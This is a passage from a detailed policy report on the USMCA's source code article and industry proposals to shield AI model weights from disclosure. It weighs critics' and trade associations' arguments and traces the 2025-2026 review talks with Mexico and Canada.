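Rethink Trade has compiled the longest list. The American Economic Liberties Project's *100+ U.S. State Bills Jeopardized by Big Tech-Supported "Digital Trade" Scheme* (2024) describes its tracker, which covers bills on repair, AI, children's safety and privacy in 42 states and Washington, D.C. Wallach added a Texas law in *The Digital Trade Trap*, a March 2025 article in Compact that appealed to President Trump's views on national sovereignty. The fullest list for Canada appeared in The Monitor, the magazine of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, before the November 2024 US election.

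| Critic | Laws and bills named | What the critic says the rules would obstruct |
|---|---|---|
| American Economic Liberties Project, March 2023 | American Data Privacy and Protection Act; Facial Recognition Act of 2022 (both federal bills) | Civil rights rules for algorithms; required testing |
| American Economic Liberties Project, September 2024 | 39 state AI bills, six of them enacted, in California, Colorado, Idaho and Maryland; 60 repair bills, eight of them enacted | Independent audits of AI; sharing of repair tools that depend on algorithms |
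| Wallach in Compact, March 2025 | Texas's SCOPE Act of 2023, on children's online safety | Disclosure of algorithmic information to outside researchers |
| Public Citizen, October 2025 | State laws that require audits of hiring algorithms; repair laws | Checks for bias; access to code for repairs |
| Members of Congress, November 2025 | Repair laws in six states; the federal REPAIR Act; proposals for outside AI audits | Access to diagnostic software, digital keys and firmware; audits that need code |
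| The Monitor, 2024 | Canada's digital services tax; possible rules on AI, children's use of social media and app-based work | Checking companies' tax data; examining harmful or discriminatory algorithms |

A bill's inclusion in the tracker means only that Rethink Trade thinks digital trade rules could affect it. The tracker covers rules on data transfers as well as source code. One of the Canadian examples no longer applies because Canada has withdrawn its digital services tax.

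The think tank ITIF disputes the best-known entry, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. Its *USTR Tai's Justification to Take a Time Out on Digital Trade* (2023) argues that the USMCA would not have prevented the act, since the bill neither forced companies to keep data in the country nor discriminated against foreign companies. That argument addresses the treaty's rules on data and discrimination, but not Rethink Trade's objection, which was about the bill's rules for algorithms.

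The Texas law and the repair laws support the critics' argument better, at least as the critics describe them, because these laws require companies to share information with researchers, owners or repair shops. The article's permission for investigations covers only disclosure to a regulator. Even so, a law would conflict with the article only if the article's other conditions were met, including Canadian or Mexican ownership of the software.

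### Winning in a treaty what failed in Congress

Congress can repeal a statute on its own, but the United States can remove Article 19.16 only with the consent of Canada and Mexico or by leaving the whole agreement, including the parts that carmakers and farmers depend on. The American Economic Liberties Project sees a particular danger in making such a commitment early. It argued that because Congress had not yet set national rules for privacy or AI, trade negotiators were "effectively" making US law when they agreed to international rules.

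Rethink Trade calls this "international preemption", by analogy with the rule that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. The analogy is loose, since an act of Congress prevails over the USMCA in American courts. Trade rules may still make a bill harder to pass, because its opponents could tell legislators that it violates a treaty and invites retaliation. That warning would carry more weight in Canada or Mexico than in the United States, since both depend far more on the American market than the United States does on theirs.

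Public Citizen connects the trade campaign to a 2025 fight over state laws. Supporters of a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws tried to include it in the One Big Beautiful Bill, a tax and spending law, but failed after a public outcry and opposition from both parties. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which assigned a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Six days later, Public Citizen argued that the industry was using trade agreements "to a similar end" on a global scale. Warren and Schakowsky drew the same parallel in their July 2026 letter.

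The timing supports only part of this. Negotiators wrote the existing source code article in 2018, so it cannot be a response to a defeat in 2025. The parallel fits the industry's newer requests, especially CCIA's request on model weights, which companies and their associations filed a few months after the moratorium failed. The moratorium was also much broader than the source code article, because it would have suspended state AI regulation in general, including rules on chatbots and deepfakes that have nothing to do with source code.

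The executive order could make the treaty more useful to opponents of state regulation. Only the federal government can sue a state for breaching the USMCA, and the Justice Department now has a task force of lawyers whose job is to find grounds for challenging state AI laws. A state law that demanded code from Canadian or Mexican software owners would provide such grounds. Public Citizen does not claim that the task force has tried this.

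The critics also offer a reason why trade officials might be more receptive than Congress. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Regulatory Capture in Digital Trade Policy* summarises research by Wendy Li of the University of Wisconsin, who found that technology lobbyists had persuaded officials that the industry's interests in digital trade were the same as the country's. If Li is right, the companies had little need for a corrupt bargain, because negotiators already believed that helping the industry served the public.

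### Warren's campaign, 2023 to 2025

Warren had questioned the Commerce Department's dealings with technology companies since 2021, and took up Rethink Trade's argument in 2023. On 15 March she and Schakowsky spoke at the launch of its first paper. "Giant corporations have this one great trick", Warren said. She said they sent lobbyists to rig a trade deal whenever regulators looked likely to restrict them. Her immediate target was the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF), which the Biden administration was negotiating with 13 other countries.

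On 24 April, Warren and six other lawmakers, again including Schakowsky, wrote to Tai and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Senators Slam Big Tech Bias in IPEF*, they feared that the new rules would hinder the government's efforts to promote competition, regulate AI and protect privacy. The passages in Vote Smart's *Senator Warren, Lawmakers Reiterate Concern over Big Tech Pushing Digital Trade Rules* (2023) are mostly about competition, and in them the lawmakers insist that regulating Google or Amazon is not "trade discrimination".

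Warren published her evidence on 2 May in *Big Tech's Big Con* (2023), a report by her office. It drew on emails that the advocacy group Demand Progress had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. In August 2021, for example, the Google lobbyist Karan Bhatia, a former deputy trade representative, asked Tai to raise concerns with South Korea about a pending telecommunications bill. Tai replied the next day and agreed to contact her counterparts in Seoul. Other emails show USTR staff seeking meetings with Amazon's lobbyists to discuss the Indo-Pacific talks.

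These emails are good evidence that the companies had easy access to senior officials and sometimes got help. They are weaker evidence about AI oversight, since none of the exchanges in the executive summary mentions source code. Warren's office asserted that the USMCA "severely limits" regulators' ability to screen algorithms for racial bias, but in the surrounding argument it borrowed Rethink Trade's language about trade rules that "excavate the policy space" of Congress. The report therefore contributed new facts about lobbying but little new legal argument.

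Warren's office recommended that trade officials reject the industry's digital agenda, publish the Indo-Pacific negotiating texts, disclose their outside contacts, and close the revolving door between their agencies and large companies. The critics got much of what they wanted on the digital agenda. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew US support at the WTO for proposed rules on source code and data flows. According to Public Citizen, it also chose not to pursue such rules in the Indo-Pacific talks. Neither decision changed the USMCA.

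It is hard to say how much of this was Warren's doing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the WTO decision, says released emails suggest her office knew of the deliberations by the end of August. It says her staff later coordinated closely with USTR on defending the decision and asked the agency to edit a letter to President Biden. The Chamber also says Wallach's January memo led to some of USTR's actions that year. If this account is right, the critics had some of the same private access that Warren had condemned when Amazon and Google had it, although a senator's staff have a better claim to it than a company's lobbyists.

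In December 2023 Warren and her allies asked Biden to keep rejecting claims that the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest online platforms, was an illegal trade barrier. Vote Smart's *Warren, Klobuchar, Scanlon, Lawmakers Urge President Biden to Continue Supporting Efforts* (2023) reproduces part of their letter.

Warren sent her next major letter on 28 May 2025, to a far less sympathetic administration. She told Greer, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the bilateral talks begun under threat of tariffs might serve technology companies at the expense of workers and consumers. *Warren Presses Trump Trade Officials' Prioritizing Big Tech-Friendly Trade Deals* (2025), published by her office, presents circumstantial evidence: the companies' donations to Trump's inauguration, their success in winning tariff exemptions, and a list of ten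 "unfair digital trade practices" that USTR had posted online, which included EU laws the companies had complained about. The Next Web reports that Warren named Apple, Amazon, Meta and Google as funders of the groups lobbying USTR.

She also asked the three officials for details of their contacts with technology executives, according to Reuters' *Democrat Warren raises concern that US tariff deals will favor Big Tech* (2025). Their departments did not respond to Reuters. By then Warren had shifted her emphasis from treaty clauses to tariffs as a means of pressure, and her office's announcement of the letter does not mention source code. She repeated the tariff charge in her March 2026 letter about Grok, which her office announced on 1 April, and returned to the source code article that July.

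### Delete the clause or rewrite it

Melinda St. Louis, who directs Public Citizen's trade program, told USTR at a hearing on 3 December 2025 that the group wants the source code article removed (St. Louis (2025), in *Testimony of Melinda St. Louis*). Warren and Schakowsky also want it removed.

Jayapal, Goodlander and 15 other House members also want to delete Article 19.16, but they would keep and rewrite related provisions. Their version of the non-discrimination clause, based on the US-Korea trade agreement, would forbid deliberate discrimination but allow competition laws that happen to affect large American companies most. They would also let governments restrict data transfers for legitimate public policy reasons without having to prove that the restrictions are necessary.

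The House members call the source code article "redundant" because WTO rules already require governments to protect trade secrets, such as the confidential data that companies submit when they seek approval for a medicine. This is only partly right, because the WTO rule they describe limits what officials may do with secrets they already hold, whereas Article 19.16 limits when officials may demand them. Deleting the article would remove that second protection, which is what the members want. Their argument is also in tension with their support for outside audits, because they say the WTO rule stops governments from passing confidential information to third parties. A law could avoid this problem by requiring the company to give its code directly to an auditor bound to secrecy.

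Researchers at Oxford are open to a compromise. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024), which covers Britain's trade agreements, accepts that companies have legitimate reasons to keep code confidential but holds that regulators need access for conformity checks and audits. It recommends that governments either remove source code clauses or revise them to protect trade secrets while leaving room for AI regulation. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives likewise asks Canada and Mexico to press for reform of the digital trade chapter, but does not insist on deleting the article.

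A revision of this kind to the USMCA would need to let regulators examine code routinely before a product goes on sale, and let independent auditors see it under a duty of confidentiality. Adding another exception for investigations would not be enough. Companies would keep their protection against a government that demanded code to pass it to a local competitor, but they would lose most of their protection against the deposit laws that the critics want to make possible.

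## The industry's case for source code and AI clauses

Software companies want to keep Article 19.16 because a government that can demand source code can also pass it to a local competitor or lose it to thieves. They say regulators can still get code when they investigate a particular product, and that the article has not blocked any reasonable American law. Most of the associations that wrote to USTR in autumn 2025 asked only that it preserve the article. CCIA also proposed a new commitment on model weights, which led to Warren and Schakowsky's charge.

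### Forced transfer and theft

The industry usually cites China, where regulators adopted rules in late 2014 requiring companies that sold computer equipment to banks to hand over source code. The regulators suspended the rules the next year, after foreign companies and governments objected. A company facing such a demand must either hand over its code or forgo the market. ITIF's *Comments to USTR Regarding the Trade Agreement* lists forced technology transfer among the Chinese government's "predatory practices". ACT, an association of app developers, objects to source code "escrowing", which requires a company to deposit its code before it can sell.

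China is not a member of the USMCA, so this argument depends on precedent. If the United States accepts that Canada may require source code from every seller, it will be harder to object to the same demand from China. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025) warns that changing the digital rules would weaken the US government's position against barriers in other markets. It adds that other countries have since copied the rules into agreements among themselves. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI Exports Program Comments* lists "forced algorithm disclosure" as an obstacle to selling American AI abroad.

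In its story on the July letter, Reuters quoted the Telecommunications Industry Association, which represents about 400 makers and suppliers of network equipment. The remark came from comments to an annual consultation on trade barriers around the world, in which TIA (2025) urged USTR to resist efforts "by China and others to mandate source code disclosure". Quoted out of context, concern about China can look like concern about North America. In its separate comments on the USMCA, TIA supported the agreement's digital trade protections in general terms.

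The industry says much less about Canada and Mexico. CCIA complains about the two countries' policies on payments to news publishers, streaming, digital taxes, cloud computing and telecommunications, but not about demands for source code or model weights. The nearest example is a Mexican proposal to give the tax authority permanent, real-time access to the systems and records of digital service providers, which would expose business data rather than code. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, objected to the proposal (CTA, 2025). Companies could answer that Canada and Mexico do not demand code or model weights because the article forbids it. This is as hard to test as the critics' claim that the article discourages legislatures from passing AI laws.

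Theft is a more serious risk for weights than for source code. The source code of a modern AI model does not include the results of its training, but someone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can train it further to remove its safeguards. Once the weights are stolen, the developer cannot make them secret again. A regulator that collected weights from every developer would also put the industry's most valuable files in one place. CCIA gave no reason for its request on weights, but the risk of theft is the best one available.

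In their July letter, the two Members of Congress replied that the existing article is "far broader" than protection from theft requires. They have a point, because the article also restricts demands to read code on the company's own machines, where the risk of theft is much smaller. Officials could also test a model on the developer's servers without copying its weights. But these precautions would not reassure a company that distrusts the government inspecting it, which is the problem in China.

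Public Citizen points out that the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan praises open models, whose developers publish the weights, as valuable for innovation and academic research. This shows that publication can do good, but not that governments should compel it, since a company that chooses to publish its weights has decided that its business can withstand doing so.

### Access in specific cases, and the missing blocked law

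The industry responds to the charge of secrecy by arguing that Article 19.16 already lets regulators demand code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination. Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, a fellow at the Law Commission of Canada, argues in Policy Options (2026) that this access comes "only after harm has occurred and a complaint has been filed". This overstates the limit, since an inspection need not start with a complaint. He proposes letting labour and consumer regulators audit defined categories of algorithmic systems on a fixed schedule, while the article would continue to protect other software. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, also wants Canada to seek an amendment that authorises "preventative auditing" of AI systems.

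Such audits could take place on the company's premises under a duty of secrecy, which would address much of the concern about theft. Companies could still object that routine audits would expose their code to many more people than occasional investigations do.

CCIA's boldest claim is that there is "no credible evidence" that the existing rules would constrain reasonable changes to American law, enacted or proposed. The claim has good support. The article protects only Canadian and Mexican owners from American rules, Congress can override it in American courts, and no country has won a case under it.

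The Business Software Alliance (BSA) disputes the criticism that related trade rules on data conflict with American limits on bulk data sales to countries such as China. BSA's *Comments on the Operation of the USMCA* (2025) quotes a 2024 Justice Department notice which concluded that trade agreements permit such limits, partly because of their security exceptions. This is a fair answer on data sales to hostile countries, but a consumer agency that wanted to audit hiring software could not easily rely on a security exception.

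CCIA's claim is also hard to disprove, because the group could call any law that conflicts with the article unreasonable. Jayapal and other House members cited repair laws and AI audit proposals that might conflict with the article, but it hasn't blocked any of them.

CCIA made the claim only about the United States, and it is probably right about the American laws now in force. That should not reassure Canadian legislators, though. American companies own many of the leading cloud services and AI models, so a Canadian or Mexican law on AI would conflict with the article far more often than an American one would.

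### CCIA's proposed AI annex

CCIA filed its comments on 2 November 2025. It put American exports of digitally enabled services to Canada and Mexico at about $75 billion in 2024, up 18 percent since 2022, and said the USMCA's rules had helped. Its first request was that the governments leave the digital trade chapter unchanged, since renegotiation might weaken it. The headline of its press release was also about preserving the chapter (CCIA, 2025).

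CCIA then listed additions for the governments to consider if they had a chance to improve the agreement. One was an annex "for the Promotion of Artificial Intelligence", in which the three countries would promise not to require "disclosure of AI model weights as a condition for marketing an AI application". CCIA did not say whether "disclosure" meant only publication or also confidential access for a regulator. It also did not say whether investigators could demand the weights of a product already on sale, though the reference to marketing suggests they could.

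Other items in the annex might restrict regulators more. Mandatory AI rules would have to be based on risk and avoid "arbitrary numerical thresholds" of users or computing power that disadvantage specific suppliers. Legislators use such thresholds to spare small companies and focus on the most capable systems. California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Any such figure is somewhat arbitrary, so another government could challenge it. CCIA is reasonably concerned that a government could choose a threshold that covers a few American companies but not equally risky local rivals. Public Citizen answers that size, market control and systemic risk justify heavier duties for the largest platforms.

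Technical requirements for AI would rely, where possible, on open standards developed by industry and agreed by consensus. The three countries would also recognise each other's conformity assessments, which are checks that a product meets a requirement. If Canada required a test for bias before hiring software went on sale, it would have to accept results from the United States. Canada could still decide what the test must show, and companies would avoid paying for it twice. But Canadian officials would depend on testers they do not supervise. Public Citizen objects to the industry's preference for voluntary standards, especially for data protection and cybersecurity.

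The annex would also require copyright exceptions that let developers train models without liability. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *U.S. tech groups want to use USMCA* that several other groups made similar requests. But the music industry, publishers and film producers told USTR to leave AI exceptions out of the agreement. The International Intellectual Property Alliance, which speaks for many of them, said there was "no evidence" to support a broad exception. The Canadian government would not say whether it was open to one, though its AI minister had said he supported "in principle" the idea that creators have a right to payment.

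Some of the remaining items could help regulators. The three governments would set up a forum to share ways of identifying and reducing AI risks, and exchange test results where no standards exist yet. They would also distinguish between companies that develop AI systems and those that deploy them, avoid favouring open or closed models in policy recommendations, and confirm that the agreement's main rules on digital trade, services and investment apply to AI.

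### How the request changed as others repeated it

Warren and Schakowsky were right that an industry group had asked for a limit on demands concerning model weights. But they relied on Public Citizen's summary, which described the request more broadly than the group had, and their own description was broader still.

| Who described the request | What governments could not do | When the limit would apply |
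|---|---|---|
| CCIA, November 2025 | Mandate "disclosure of AI model weights" | As a condition for marketing an AI application |
| Public Citizen, December 2025 | Request "information on AI model weights" | As a condition for market access |
| Policy Options, May 2026 | Make companies reveal the "inner workings of AI systems" | Before an AI product can go on sale in Canada |
| Members of Congress, July 2026 | Request information on how model weights "operate" | At any time |

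Suppose Canada required every developer to report, before launch, how many weights its model has and how it protects them from theft. CCIA's wording would allow this because the developer would not have to disclose the weights themselves, but Public Citizen's wording would forbid it because the report contains information about weights.

Suppose a chatbot already on sale has encouraged a teenager to self-harm, and a regulator asks the developer to explain why the model answered as it did. CCIA's and Public Citizen's versions would both allow the question, because answering it is not a condition of entering the market. The version in the July letter would forbid it, giving AI companies an extraordinary privilege that CCIA did not ask for.

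Public Citizen wrote that industry groups in general wanted to limit AI standards and transparency rules, and gave CCIA's request on weights as one example. Warren and Schakowsky's letter quoted the general statement but presented the bar on information about weights as the means of achieving those limits. The letter does not mention the thresholds or the mutual recognition of tests, which are better evidence for the general statement.

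In *Policy Options*, Rahimian Bajgiran describes an annex that "the U.S. is proposing", although he says earlier in the article that CCIA's submissions are not government policy. He warns that the annex would rule out the kind of technical documentation the EU requires and British-style testing before release. CCIA's line on weights would rule out neither, because a developer can provide documentation and submit to tests without disclosing its weights.

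The industry also paraphrases the existing treaty loosely, making it sound more protective than it is. BSA urges the governments to "continue to prohibit" forced disclosure of source code, algorithms "or other trade secrets", but Article 19.16 does not mention other trade secrets. If it did, it would almost certainly cover the model weights that companies keep confidential. CTA includes encryption keys in its account of the digital trade rules, though the agreement's main protection for encryption is in an annex to a different chapter.

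### What the other groups asked for

In February 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) told the Senate Finance Committee that companies should not have to provide access to source code, algorithms, "model parameters" or encryption keys as a condition of market access "or operation". The lawmakers did not cite this statement, but it is the closest match to their charge. Model parameters are, in practice, the weights. The Chamber's version is broader than CCIA's because it covers access as well as disclosure, and because "operation" could include duties that apply after a product goes on sale. It is uncertain whether the present article prohibits a law requiring companies to file their code every year, but the Chamber's rule probably would.

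The Chamber would allow narrow exceptions with safeguards such as judicial review. It said its request would "modernize" the existing protections "in implementation", and in the same statement warned against reopening settled text in ways that would weaken it. But the three governments would almost certainly have to agree on new text to add a duty about model parameters.

TechNet, a network of technology executives with more than 100 member companies, also wanted an AI annex. It asked that the annex affirm copyright exceptions and that the three countries avoid "overly prescriptive" or conflicting AI rules (TechNet, 2025). It did not mention model weights.

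| Group | Existing source code protection | Request on model weights | Other requests on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Keep | No mandatory disclosure as a condition for marketing | Annex with limits on thresholds, copyright exceptions and industry standards |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Keep and modernise | No forced access as a condition of market access or operation | Work on AI in a new digital trade committee |
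| TechNet | Keep | None | Annex on copyright exceptions and compatible, restrained regulation |
| BSA | Keep | None | Secure supply of AI components; voluntary industry standards |
| CTA | Keep | None | Copyright exceptions, restrained regulation and common standards |
| ITIF | Keep | None | A broader chapter covering AI, hardware and security |

CTA made most of its AI requests through an existing committee on technical standards, so they would not require new treaty text. It proposed banning user and revenue thresholds aimed at American companies, but only if the governments decided to renegotiate. It also asked Canada to amend its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that had died in Parliament ten months earlier.

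BSA seems to give higher priority to other parts of the digital trade chapter. When Joseph Whitlock testified for the group in December 2025, he stressed the articles on moving data across borders and on where companies keep their computers (Whitlock (2025), in *Hearing Testimony regarding the USMCA Six-Year Review*).

One of ITIF's proposals could matter more to public agencies than protection of weights, which it did not ask for. In November 2025 it complained that the exclusion for government procurement weakens the protection of source code. In July 2026 it proposed keeping the exclusion only where a government shows that it must store data locally to protect classified or similarly sensitive information, and the other two countries do not object. Taken literally, the proposal would bring most government software purchases under Article 19.16. A city buying software to rank housing applicants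 could then find it harder to insist on seeing the code.

Public Citizen also reviewed comments from the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta. It does not say that the council made any request about model weights, and it quotes only the council president's general praise for the Trump administration's work.

Outside the trade associations, Diego Marroquín Bitar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends keeping AI out of the digital trade chapter. In *Reinforce, Don’t Reopen*, he argues that reopening the chapter would create uncertainty for a region with more than $250 billion a year in digital trade. He suggests a side letter with common definitions of AI risk, mutual recognition of safety standards and a permanent working group. That would give companies some of the compatibility they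 want without a new limit on access to model weights.

### The AI companies behind the requests

According to Hemmadi, TechNet's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, the Canadian developer Cohere, and the media-generation companies ElevenLabs and Runway. Hemmadi mentions no separate comments from OpenAI or Anthropic. IBM filed its own comments, asking the three countries not to restrict the use of lawfully accessible commercial text for AI training.

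Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta belong to both TechNet and CCIA, so they are more closely connected to the request on weights. *Policy Options* also lists Microsoft as a CCIA member. Membership does not show that any of these companies wrote or approved the request, since associations often file positions that matter to only some of their members.

In their July letter, Warren and Schakowsky wrote about "Big Tech lobbyists", a phrase that fits CCIA better than it fits OpenAI or Anthropic. Readers might think first of those two companies because The Next Web and Reuters both put "AI firms" in their headlines about the letter. TechNet, the association known to represent both companies, asked for lighter AI regulation and copyright exceptions but not for secrecy of model weights.

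## The US government's position and the state of the negotiations

No government has published a proposal to delete Article 19.16 or extend it to model weights. The US government promoted source code clauses for years, dropped its support for one at the WTO in 2023, and has said little in public about them since President Trump returned to office. The talks since the joint review of 1 July 2026 have mostly concerned tariffs, and the digital disputes raised in them were about streaming and payments.

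### How the US view of source code clauses changed

Administrations of both parties backed these clauses. The Obama administration negotiated one in the Trans-Pacific Partnership. The first Trump administration put a version that also covers algorithms into the USMCA and repeated it almost word for word in a digital trade agreement with Japan. It signed the Japan agreement in October 2019 and brought it into force without a vote in Congress. In 2019 it also proposed a similar rule at the WTO, where dozens of members were starting to negotiate an agreement on electronic commerce.

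In October 2023, USTR, then under Katherine Tai, told the other WTO negotiators in Geneva that the Biden administration no longer supported the proposals on source code, on moving data across borders, or on where companies keep their computers. It said that many countries, including the United States, were still working out how to regulate data and source code, and that binding trade rules might prejudge those debates. Tai later argued that it would be malpractice for her to settle such questions in a trade agreement before Congress had. USTR was arguing for waiting, and did not claim that a source code clause had already blocked an American law.

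Tai's reason was stronger at the WTO than it would have been for the USMCA. Article 19.16 of the USMCA protects only Canadian and Mexican code owners from American rules. A WTO rule with the same wording would have protected owners in about 90 economies, including China and the EU's members, so a US law requiring access to AI code would have been far more likely to breach it. The Biden administration left the clauses with Canada, Mexico and Japan in force.

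Ron Wyden, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Finance Committee, called the decision a win for China, and he and Mike Crapo, the committee's senior Republican, urged President Biden to change course. They feared that other governments would write the rules for digital trade if the United States stopped trying to. The benefit to China is easy to overstate, since China was taking part in the same negotiations and was unlikely to accept rules that would have required it to change its own laws. But the other governments did carry on, as the senators had feared. In July 2024 most of the negotiating governments settled on a text that contained no source code rule, and the United States did not endorse it. By May 2026, according to ICPA, 67 WTO members had adopted an interim route towards an agreement on electronic commerce.

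The second Trump administration has little reason to share Tai's concern for regulators, since it has assigned Justice Department lawyers to challenge state AI laws. In September 2026 USTR invited companies to report foreign trade barriers for its annual survey, including limits on data flows and "other restrictive technology requirements". A demand for source code would fit that description, though the government doesn't have to act on the complaints it receives. ICPA expects the United States to defend strong protection against forced disclosure of source code. That is a reasonable guess, but USTR has not stated that position for the joint review.

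### What Greer demanded in December 2025

On 16 and 17 December 2025, Greer briefed two congressional committees in closed session and published his opening remarks, which were his fullest public account of what he wanted from the review. In *Opening Statement for House Ways and Means and Senate Finance Committees*, Greer (2025) said that a "rubberstamp" of the agreement was not in the national interest and that he would recommend renewal only if Canada and Mexico resolved the problems he listed.

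Nine of the list's 20 items are for Mexico, six are for Canada and five are for both. Most concern goods, farming, energy and labour. Greer wanted both countries, for example, to agree to stricter rules on which industrial goods count as North American, and to align more closely with the United States on tariffs, export controls and the screening of foreign investment.

Two of the demands are about digital services. Greer objected to Canada's Online Streaming Act, which can require foreign streaming services to support Canadian programming, and to its Online News Act, which makes large platforms pay news publishers. He also wanted Mexico to let American payment companies process domestic transactions on their own networks, which he said it had promised in the USMCA. A third demand, about how Mexico calculates its annual fee for using radio frequencies, affects telephone companies more than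 software companies. None of the 20 demands mentions source code, algorithms or model weights.

Greer mentioned AI only in his summary of what others had told USTR. The agency had received 1,514 written comments and heard nearly 150 witnesses over three days, and two of the 30 panels covered digital issues. Greer reported that CCIA wanted the core digital rules left alone but recommended an AI annex if the government did pursue changes. He described the annex as a forum for coordinating policy and "a vehicle for new AI commitments", but did not mention that one of those commitments would limit the disclosure of model weights. He also reported the opposing views of Rethink Trade and Public Citizen, and endorsed neither side.

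The statement is good evidence that, in December 2025, the administration had not publicly made secrecy for model weights a condition of renewing the USMCA. It is much weaker evidence about private or later requests. Greer called the list "non-exhaustive", and the government was already asking for more than he published. Luis Rosendo Gutiérrez Romano, Mexico's undersecretary for foreign trade, said in September 2026 that the American list of requests to Mexico had grown from 54 points to about 90. He attributed the growth to existing requests splitting into several parts. The full list is not public, and ICPA thinks it probably includes Mexico's plans to regulate digital platforms.

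Greer's silence about source code also does not mean he is indifferent to Article 19.16. The article already protects American companies in Canada and Mexico, so he would need to raise the subject only if he wanted to extend or remove it.

The United States could also get a promise on model weights without amending the USMCA. Greer told the committees that he would settle some problems with each country separately and that others, such as rules of origin, might need all three countries to agree. Changing Article 19.16 requires all three, but Mexico or Canada could agree not to demand model weights in a separate deal with the United States. The agreement with Japan shows that a president can conclude a digital deal without a vote in Congress. Anyone looking for AI provisions therefore has to check any bilateral deals as well as the text of Chapter 19.

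### The talks with Mexico

The United States and Mexico held three rounds of talks on the review, according to AS/COA's *Tracking the U.S.-Mexico Talks in the USMCA Review*. The third ran from 22 to 24 July 2026. Greer and Marcelo Ebrard, Mexico's economy secretary, said in a joint statement that the subjects under discussion were economic security, labour, agriculture, steel and aluminium, cars, and electronic payments. Electronic payments were the only digital subject listed.

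Forbes México's *Jefe de Comercio de EU busca alcanzar acuerdos provisionales sobre el T-MEC* (2026) reports that Greer told the Senate Finance Committee on 23 July that he hoped to reach interim arrangements on the USMCA before the end of the year. The fourth round of talks then slipped from September to October, and on 16 October Ebrard said only that he expected it before the end of 2026. He denied a press report that the talks had stalled. He said he wanted the American tariff on cars cut from 25 to 15 percent.

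Mexico's Congress was meanwhile considering a bill on electronic payments. The lower house passed it on 6 October by 330 votes to 122, and Senate committees approved it on 14 October. The bill would push businesses to accept payments by phone and QR code. The press coverage that ICPA reviewed did not mention foreign payment networks, so it is unclear whether the law would help satisfy Greer's demand or add to the dispute.

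President Claudia Sheinbaum met Trump on 18 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen and said afterwards that the negotiators were "very far along" (Percival, 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*). On 1 December Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met Ebrard to refine an interim deal, which the two governments hoped to present at the G20 summit in Florida in mid-December. *Trump y Sheinbaum podrían firmar un acuerdo comercial el 14 de diciembre* (unomasuno, 2026) bases this account on Politico's interviews with three unnamed people.

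Sheinbaum described the planned deal more narrowly on 4 December, saying she wanted a "long-term" agreement on the American tariffs on cars, steel and aluminium, separate from the review of the USMCA, as quoted in Diario de Yucatán's *México buscará un acuerdo arancelario con Estados Unidos* (2026). The agreement would run alongside the review without replacing it, according to Mejía's *Acuerdo que se firmará con EU en el G-20 es sobre aranceles* (2026). If the deal matches her description, it will leave the digital trade chapter for later. Neither government has published a draft, so it isn't yet possible to check whether the deal includes a promise on AI.

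### The break with Canada

Greer had wider complaints about Canada. When he blocked the extension in July, he said the White House was worried that China could use Canada to get into the American market (Global News' *U.S. flags concerns over Canada's ties to China* (2026)). The two governments negotiated through the summer, but Canada suspended the talks on 22 August.

Prime Minister Mark Carney said that the United States had tried to limit Canada's freedom to sign trade agreements with other countries, threatened its protections for language and culture, and insisted on steep tariffs on some vehicles. The CTV News article *Trump official who derailed trade talks is now reviving them* (Kapelos and Ha, 2026) reports that people close to the Canadian team blamed Lutnick for introducing demands on these subjects in the last few days. Greer denies that French-language rules were a major obstacle,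 and said in September that Canada had walked away from a nearly finished deal.

One of the cultural disputes was over "discoverability" rules that Canada's broadcasting regulator is preparing, which would require streaming services to make Canadian programmes easier to find. Carney told Parliament that American demands on these rules were one reason he ended the talks. The rules could affect what a service's recommendation algorithm shows to viewers, but a regulator could check compliance by looking at the recommendations, without seeing any source code. The USMCA exempts most Canadian cultural measures, and a Canadian minister called that exemption a red line. On Carney's account, American negotiators were using the talks to seek limits on digital regulation that the treaty mostly does not restrict. This supports Warren's general concern about trade pressure better than her specific concern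 about source code.

The United States imposed tariffs soon after the talks failed, using Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which lets a president place extra duties on countries that discriminate against American commerce. *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026) estimates that about $20 billion of Canadian goods now face a 50 percent tariff. The dates and measures below come from ICPA and from *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*, by the Newsweek journalist Percival (2026).

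| When | Who acted | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | United States | 50 percent tariffs on a range of goods, including furniture, electronics, machinery and textiles |
| 8 September 2026 | Canada | Tariffs of 15, 25 or 50 percent on C$27.6 billion of American goods, including electronics |
| 29 September 2026 | United States | Import bans on certain alcoholic drinks, dairy products and vehicles |
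| 1 January 2027 (threatened) | United States | Tariff on Canadian vehicles and parts to rise from 25 to 50 percent |

The new American tariffs have no general exemption for goods that qualify for duty-free treatment under the USMCA. The treaty is still in force but leaves many Canadian exporters unprotected, which gives Canada a reason to make concessions on other subjects in return for tariff relief.

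Dominic LeBlanc, the Canadian minister for trade with the United States, said in September that Canadian and US officials were still talking, although there were no formal negotiations (BNN Bloomberg's *Conversations on trade with U.S. officials haven't stopped* (2026)). Lutnick approached Canada again in late October, and Kapelos and Ha report that he focused the discussions on steel, aluminium, lumber and cars. Carney and Trump met for just under 20 minutes in Shenzhen on 18 November. Carney described the negotiations as "two steps forward, one step back".

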